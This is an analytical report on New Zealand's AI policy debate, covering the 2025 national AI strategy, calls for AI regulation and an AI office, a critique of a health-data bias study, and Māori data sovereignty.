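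The May draft does not name Witbrock. It quotes the executive council of the AI Forum, of which he is a member, as hoping that New Zealand will be "a world-leading hub for responsible AI innovation" by 2030, but the council's statement can't be treated as his. The other quotations come from Albert Bifet, who co-chairs the AI Researchers Association, and Jess Robertson, a government research scientist. According to the Cabinet paper, officials consulted universities and industry bodies in April 2025. The paper lists no individuals, so it does not show whether they consulted Witbrock.

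Nearly everyone in the consultation wanted a strategy, and many also wanted more government intervention, including investment in "national capabilities and infrastructure". The government adopted a strategy but largely declined to intervene more.

The draft also had four measures of success: AI spending under the research tax credit, business use of AI, enrolments in relevant courses, and New Zealand's place in an international ranking. None had a numerical target, but each would have let people check whether things were improving. The published strategy has no such measures. Mace (2025) reported in *Govt’s AI ‘strategy’ is nothing of the sort, says tech sector* that technology industry figures criticised the strategy for this when it came out.

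### Whether New Zealand needs an AI law

On the day the strategy was released, Lensen told the Science Media Centre that principles alone were "not nearly sufficient" to reduce harm and bias, and that the country needed clear laws and well-funded enforcement. Lensen gave the example of healthcare software bought from the United States, which may work less well for New Zealand's population because it was designed around American patients. Lensen found no guidance in the strategy on testing for this. The May draft had come closer to addressing the problem, saying that officials were exploring "risk-based, proportionate regulation for AI medical technology". The final version omits that line, although this doesn't prove that the work stopped.

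Business groups were happier with the strategy. In RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025), Simon Bridges of the Auckland Business Chamber said it would give clarity to small firms that were unsure where to start. Richard Wagstaff, president of the Council of Trade Unions, replied that light-touch regulation would do nothing to protect workers, and singled out clerical and administrative staff, the group Witbrock had expected AI to displace first.

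On 1 September 2025, more than 20 experts published an open letter to Prime Minister Christopher Luxon and opposition leader Chris Hipkins, according to IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation*. Lensen wrote it with Chris McGavin, the co-director of Lensen's AI consultancy, and Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury. They asked both main parties to support risk-based regulation and set up a national AI oversight body. McGavin explained in the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation* that under a risk-based law, a spell checker would face few requirements and a facial recognition system many more. The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* reported that the Green Party's co-leaders later signed the letter too.

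Both sides say they want certainty for business. The government thinks it can provide this by promising not to add rules. McGavin and another signatory, the law lecturer Olivia Erdelyi, think businesses hold back because nobody has told them what the rules are. Knott argues in his slides, more awkwardly for the government, that most AI regulation falls on the big companies that supply the systems, so it is unclear which rules would have worried a New Zealand firm that only uses them.

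Mudgway gave the most specific argument for changing the law. The Crimes Act offence of making an intimate visual recording requires the victim to have been in a place where they could reasonably expect privacy. A fake sexual image made with AI shows an event that never happened, so there was no such place. Prosecutors would struggle to apply the offence to such images, however strictly they enforced it.

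This is a good reason to amend the Crimes Act but a weaker one for a general AI Act. Light-touch regulation, as the government defines it, allows for fixing gaps like this in existing law, but somebody has to find them. The Privacy Commissioner, who did not think New Zealand needed AI-specific regulation "at this stage", complained in the Cabinet paper of having seen no analysis of where existing rules work and where they fail. The commissioner already knew of some gaps and proposed updating the Privacy Act as a first step.

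Knott's proposal fits this problem well. Knott signed the letter but told the Science Media Centre that New Zealand does not need a "home-grown 'AI Act'" to govern how multinational companies develop their models. In Knott's view, groups of countries are better placed to do that, and New Zealand can contribute through bodies such as the OECD. Knott proposes that Parliament concentrate on how people use AI within the country, with a national body to track that use.

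Knott's example was a bill to make search engines bargain with New Zealand news organisations over the use of their work. Google had begun putting AI summaries above its search results. The summaries draw on news stories and give readers less reason to visit the sites that published them, so the bill had become partly about AI, and Knott thought neither side of Parliament had properly noticed. A general AI law might well not have covered this, but an office whose job was to look for such effects would have had a better chance of catching it.

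Lensen and McGavin, who wrote the letter, held a similar position. Lensen thought the European Union's AI Act was a good starting point but more complex than New Zealand needs, and McGavin was open to revising existing laws instead of passing a new one.

### The call for an AI office

The argument widened in September 2026, when the heads of AI companies called for international cooperation to slow development after a series of hacking incidents involving AI. New Zealand academics mostly liked the idea of a global agreement but doubted it would happen. Lensen compared it with the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer but had the advantages of a clear alternative and a much lower cost. In *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* (Mitchell, 2026), Mudgway pointed out that countries had managed to limit nuclear technology in a similarly tense period. Mudgway also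 warned against centring the safety debate on the most advanced models, because fake sexual images were already hurting people.

Several of them wanted a national AI office or institute. Lensen thought that one like Australia's would prepare the country for present and future harms and get it into international discussions. A year earlier, Knott had said that national AI safety institutes were becoming the main channel for those discussions and that New Zealand, without one, was missing some of them.

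Lensen and three colleagues had suggested in April that the country might go further and start an international effort. *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?* (Lensen, Plaut and colleagues, 2026) refers to the pledge against violent extremist content online that New Zealand and France launched after the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch. The pledge is a better precedent than votes for women for Witbrock's idea of a small country leading, because it involved foreign governments and technology companies from the start. But the companies gave up little by promising to remove terrorist videos. They would give up much more by slowing AI development, even if some of their leaders now say they want to.

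Witbrock's panel is no substitute for the proposed office, because it covers only the public service and works on what the GCDO asks of it. The office would also monitor private use of AI, advise on legislation and represent the country abroad. The 2026 review gives the office's supporters reason for caution too, because it found that a central digital body with 170 staff could still lack the expertise and authority to be much use to agencies. The new office would need both, and a small country short of AI specialists might find them hard to hire.

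Witbrock appears to have published nothing since July 2025 on the strategy, a new AI law or a slowdown. The NZ Herald's written summary of his interview about the panel, *How should AI be used in the public sector*, reports only his appointment. He is not among the signatories who told the Science Media Centre why they supported the open letter, but only some signatories did so, and he may still have signed. His 2024 objection to demanding 100% safety before anyone deploys AI does not show which side he takes, because a risk-based law would not demand it.

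## Māori data: research, panels and the limits of the record

Witbrock does not appear to have made any public statement about Māori data sovereignty. The closest is his 2024 remark to the University of Auckland that people who publicly list the ethical and cultural risks of AI are "not wrong to do so", but that it would be wrong not to weigh those risks against its "enormous potential benefits". He did not mention Māori. His comment in the same interview that existing systems often fail minorities is available only as a paraphrase. The only relevant comment in his 2019 essay is that New Zealand had mitigated colonisation "very imperfectly".

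He has contributed more through shared work, as one of eight co-authors on a research paper and one of nine members of a government health panel. All eight approved the paper, so it is fair to say he accepted its recommendations, but not to attribute any particular sentence to him. The panel's report is weaker evidence of his views, because he advised on it but did not write it.

### Bias in health records

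Vithya Yogarajan of the University of Auckland led the research for *Data and model bias in artificial intelligence for healthcare applications* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2022) and wrote the first draft. The paper's contribution statement lists Witbrock among the AI experts, without a specific task.

The larger of the paper's two datasets covers three years of records from 44 general practices. Eight researchers had checked whether health care had harmed each of 9,076 patients, counting delays and extra costs as well as injuries. They found harm in 1,505 patients and judged it preventable in 362. The other dataset covers 100 intensive-care patients at one hospital, 20 of whom died. Yogarajan and colleagues trained programs to predict which patients had been harmed, which of those had suffered preventable harm, and which intensive-care patients had died in hospital.

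They used three measures of fairness:

- **Disparate impact** is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by its rate in another. A score of 1 means equal rates, and the usual acceptable range is 0.8 to 1.25. Applied to the records, it measures bias in the data. Applied to a program's predictions, it measures bias in the program.
- **Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates. Of the patients who really were harmed, the program should detect the same share in each group.
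- **Equalised odds** requires equal false positive rates as well. Of the patients who were not harmed, the program should wrongly flag the same share in each group.

The paper's summary figures are enough to calculate a disparate impact score. Māori were 14.6% of all general-practice patients (about 1,325 people) and 12.1% of harmed patients (about 182), so their recorded rate of harm was 13.74%. New Zealand Europeans were 75.9% of all patients and 81.1% of harmed patients, a rate of 17.72%. Dividing 13.74 by 17.72 gives 0.78, just outside the acceptable range.

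The published score is 0.81, just inside the limit, and Yogarajan and colleagues conclude that these data show no bias regarding Māori. They seem to have compared Māori with all other patients rather than with New Zealand Europeans alone. That raises the score, because the other patients include Pacific people, whose recorded rate of harm was even lower.

| Group | Harm | Preventable harm, among harmed patients | Death in hospital, among intensive-care patients |
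|---|---|---|---|
| Māori | 0.81 | 1.35 | 0.82 |
| New Zealand European | 1.36 | 0.78 | 1.26 |
| Pacific | 0.74 | 1.28 | 1.21 |

The conclusion is fragile because it changes with the comparison group, and the 0.8 threshold comes from American hiring rules, so it has no special meaning for New Zealand medicine. The paper's scores for men and women, exactly 1.00 on every task, are also doubtful. Women were 52.6% of all the general-practice patients but 58.0% of those harmed, which makes their rate of harm about 1.24 times that of men.

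Less recorded harm doesn't mean Māori received safer care. When a patient can't get an appointment, there is no consultation for a reviewer to check for mistakes, and Yogarajan and colleagues note that Māori have less access to care despite greater need. They also warn that their measures don't detect any bias in what clinicians wrote down.

The more alarming score, 1.35 for preventable harm, counts only patients with recorded harm. Multiplying it by 0.81 gives 1.09, the ratio for all patients. Māori patients in the sample were thus only about 9% more likely than other patients to have suffered preventable harm, and since that involves fewer than 60 Māori patients, the difference could easily be chance. This supports the paper's main point, that a dataset can look biased or unbiased depending on the question researchers ask of it.

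The paper labels scores above 1.25 as bias "in favor" of a group. For a prediction of harm, that label is correct only if being flagged helps the patient. A clinic might offer flagged patients an extra check, but an insurer might charge them more.

### Bias from the programs

The programs added bias even where the records had passed the test. For example, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, detected harm in the disadvantaged ethnic group 0.92 times as often as in New Zealand Europeans, which is close to equal opportunity. But it wrongly flagged unharmed patients in that group only 0.70 times as often, so it failed equalised odds. For XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the same ratios were 0.95 and 1.06 on the same data. A hospital could therefore make its predictions fairer by choosing a different method, but it would have to test both to know which was fairer.

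Yogarajan and colleagues also examined three widely used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from a huge collection of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. They compared common white and Māori first names, measuring how close each set was to clinical words such as "blood" and "referral" and to a list about exercise that included "lazy" and "obese". A score of zero means no difference.

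In Facebook's embedding the score was 0.486, with white names closer to the clinical words and Māori names closer to the exercise list. In Google's it was −0.051, almost no difference. The researchers couldn't calculate a score for the third, GloVe, because it lacked too many of the words. The results are mixed evidence of prejudice, but they are good evidence that imported components can fit New Zealand badly, since a program can't treat a patient's name sensibly if its vocabulary doesn't include it.

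The result was weaker in the patients' own notes, where words connected with Māori, mostly place names, had no statistically significant relationship with harm. However, a later summary in the paper says the selected words did differ significantly. The researchers deliberately used simple programs rather than neural networks, the technology behind ChatGPT, so the study cannot show how today's chatbots would treat the same patients.

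The paper says that the design and development of AI should have "a high degree of control by Māori" because of New Zealand's long history of racism towards them. It says that hearing Māori voices is not enough, but it doesn't define control. Two of the eight authors, Te Taka Keegan and Joshua Bensemann, are listed as its Māori research academics. University ethics committees approved the study, and other researchers can ask the authors for the data. These arrangements give Māori researchers a part in the work, but control would presumably mean that people answerable to Māori communities could refuse the use of the records or stop a program.

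### The 2023 health panel

In 2023 the prime minister, Chris Hipkins, asked for a quick report on AI in health care. Witbrock joined the panel that advised on it, along with Yogarajan, Knott, Maclaurin and Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori specialist in technology and data. Witbrock declared small shareholdings in Fisher & Paykel Healthcare and in Volpara, a breast-imaging company that the panel discussed using as a large case study.

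PMCSA's minutes of the panel's 26 July meeting record the view that people should judge AI against likely outcomes, not ideal ones, followed by a warning that this must not mean "simply accepting current levels of inequality". A later point raises the concern that focusing only on reducing risk could mean missing every opportunity. The first and third points resemble what Witbrock said about safety the following year, but the minutes do not name the speakers.

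The Office of the Prime Minister's Chief Science Advisor published the final report, *Capturing the benefits of AI in healthcare for Aotearoa New Zealand*, in 2023. Under its ninth principle, whether to allow an AI system should depend on the care people are likely to receive, not on an ideal. This is close to Witbrock's later argument, but the report credits the principles to Maclaurin and Taiuru.

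The warning about inequality matters because a program can improve care for two groups and still widen the gap between them. Suppose that, among patients who have a disease, doctors miss it in 10% of New Zealand Europeans and 20% of Māori, while a program misses it in 5% and 18%. The ninth principle would allow the program because it is better than existing care for both groups, but the gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 13. The report's other principles address this by requiring AI to support equal health outcomes for Māori and by giving priority to disadvantaged groups.

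The report is much more specific about Māori data than Witbrock has ever been. It calls these data a taonga, or treasure, subject to Māori data sovereignty, and says that Māori should share in leadership and decisions from a system's inception to its monitoring. It says that systems outside New Zealand law must not store or process New Zealanders' health data, and suggests developing generative AI in the country, alone or alongside foreign products. But it also recommends that health services adopt proven tools widely and automate by default unless there is a "compelling reason not to". It acknowledges that some of its principles conflict.

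### Who should control Māori data

Daniel Wilson (Ngāpuhi, Ngāti Pikiao), a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, told Poland in 2024 that AI companies have plenty of English text but relatively little in te reo Māori, and that a program trained on unrepresentative data can discriminate. Wilson does not want companies to fix this by "simply vacuuming up more Māori information", because those data come from people and their intentions. He also thinks the usual scores for judging programs are too narrow, because a health program can be accurate about disease but leave out the spiritual, cultural and social parts of hauora, the Māori idea of wellbeing.

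Keegan, who also sits on the advisory panel that Witbrock chairs, had raised a similar concern in Waatea News' *Māori question AI data source* (2023). Keegan said that before people put questions to AI in te reo Māori, they have to ask where it gets its information and how to stop anyone misappropriating that information.

Taiuru (2025) goes further in a set of seminar slides, *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance*, which lists five principles for Māori sovereign AI. They cover data, infrastructure and code, a skilled workforce, returning profits to the Māori economy, and investment by Māori organisations. The most demanding is the second, on infrastructure and code, where Taiuru writes, "If we don't own it, we don't control it."

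By that standard, very few organisations have control. Taiuru sent official information requests to 39 government bodies. Only three kept most of their data solely in New Zealand, and 11 kept most of it solely in Australia. Twenty-eight of the 39 had nobody whose job included time for Māori data. Iwi are in much the same position. Of 85 iwi web domains Taiuru checked, 62 had both their email and their websites, including membership databases, hosted overseas.

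Local hosting is therefore a poor test of whether an iwi takes its data seriously, because small organisations find cheap foreign services hard to refuse. It may also not be enough to give an iwi control of its data. Gunasekara, the commercial law specialist, told Poland that moving data onshore is "not a solution", because even a New Zealand provider can face overseas demands for data.

In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, published a framework for protecting Māori data in AI. According to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025), it urged government agencies to add the framework to their existing policies to keep AI systems from perpetuating bias and discrimination. Kirikowhai Mikaere, its lead technician, said that Māori data sovereignty is "really not about restriction, but it's about distinction" in a global market.

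Māori experts disagree about how useful such frameworks are. West (2025), in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand*, presents the Māori Data Governance Model as a way to transform current practice. Taiuru argues in slides that several models, including Te Kāhui Raraunga's version of this one, do not work outside academic publications because researchers tend to lead them without being accountable to communities. Taiuru found that agencies had the most success when experts in data and in tikanga, or Māori custom, fitted the principles into the agency's existing rules. Te Kāhui Raraunga asked agencies to do the same three months later, so its approach and Taiuru's may be closer in practice than the criticism suggests.

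Taiuru has since produced a separate framework, He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi. According to Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026), it is meant to help Māori communities judge for themselves whether an AI system fits tikanga and upholds their data sovereignty.

### The Treaty and the national strategy

When the government published the national AI strategy in July 2025, Lensen complained to the Science Media Centre that it does not mention the Treaty of Waitangi "even once". Taiuru, who chairs the AI Forum's Māori advisory panel, viewed the strategy much more favourably, saying that its documents contain tens of references to Māori, Māori data and tikanga, which amount to the principles of Te Tiriti and a "fair and representative consideration" of Māori.

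Lensen is right about the wording. The strategy uses neither "Treaty" nor "Tiriti", as Taiuru's slides confirmed two weeks later. The word "Māori" appears only seven times in the strategy, so Taiuru presumably also counted the business guidance released with it. Most of the seven are in a short case study on cultural intellectual property. There MBIE acknowledges that companies may train AI on cultural knowledge without consent, but it sets no rule against this and says that Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori development, is "exploring ways" to prevent commercial misuse.

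They disagree mainly about whether the omission matters. Taiuru argues that strategies often leave out Māori rights, which other legal instruments still protect. One example is the Data and Statistics Act 2022, which has a Treaty clause and guides the national statistics agency. Taiuru is right that these protections remain, because a strategy can't repeal an Act. But the strategy is mainly for private companies, and the statistics agency's duty doesn't stop a foreign company from copying te reo Māori off the web.

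Taiuru's survey also suggests that existing protection is patchy, since only 16 of the 39 bodies had data policies that recognised Māori and Treaty rights. Taiuru says that the whole of government ignores the relevant recommendations of the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the Treaty. Lensen therefore seems to have the better argument about what the strategy should have said, though adding the word "Treaty" would have done little without a rule about consent.

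### Fast adoption and Māori control

Witbrock thinks New Zealand can integrate AI "more rapidly" than other countries. In some cases that would benefit Māori. If they receive worse care now, they lose the most when hospitals delay a good diagnostic tool. Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser, which transcribes te reo Māori with 92% accuracy, shows that a Māori organisation can be early to build AI as well as to use it. The health report suggested that partnership with Māori could let New Zealand lead the world on AI and Indigenous health. That is a more convincing version of Witbrock's claim that a small country can lead, because it rests on expertise that larger countries can't simply buy.

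Witbrock's image of 5 million "shareholders" in AI also partly resembles Taiuru's demand for ownership. However, Witbrock's shareholders are individuals, while Taiuru's principles are about iwi and other Māori groups. If every New Zealander held one share, Māori would be a minority, and the other shareholders could outvote them on the use of Māori data.

Buying finished products quickly is harder to reconcile with Māori control. An agency that buys an American chatbot can't give Māori a say in its inception or training, because both have already happened. Read literally, the health report's principle would rule out most of the products the government wants people to use. A weaker version, in which Māori help decide whether an agency uses a product and which data the product may access, would allow many of them, but Māori would have no control over how the model was made.

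Speed is also riskier for some decisions than for others. A hospital can drop a bad scheduling program next month, but a company can't easily remove an iwi's genealogies from a model trained on them. Taiuru's slides suggest a practical way to separate these cases by labelling data as tapu (sacred or restricted) or noa (ordinary). Tapu data would never go into generative AI. Labelling takes time and skilled staff, but an agency could then move quickly with the noa data.

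The deeper conflict is over who decides. Witbrock says people should weigh cultural risks against potential benefits, which treats those risks as one drawback among others, but he doesn't say who should do the weighing. The benefits to the whole country could far outweigh the harms even if one iwi lost control of its genealogies. Under Māori data sovereignty, the iwi would make that choice, and it could refuse even if most New Zealanders thought the offer was a good one.
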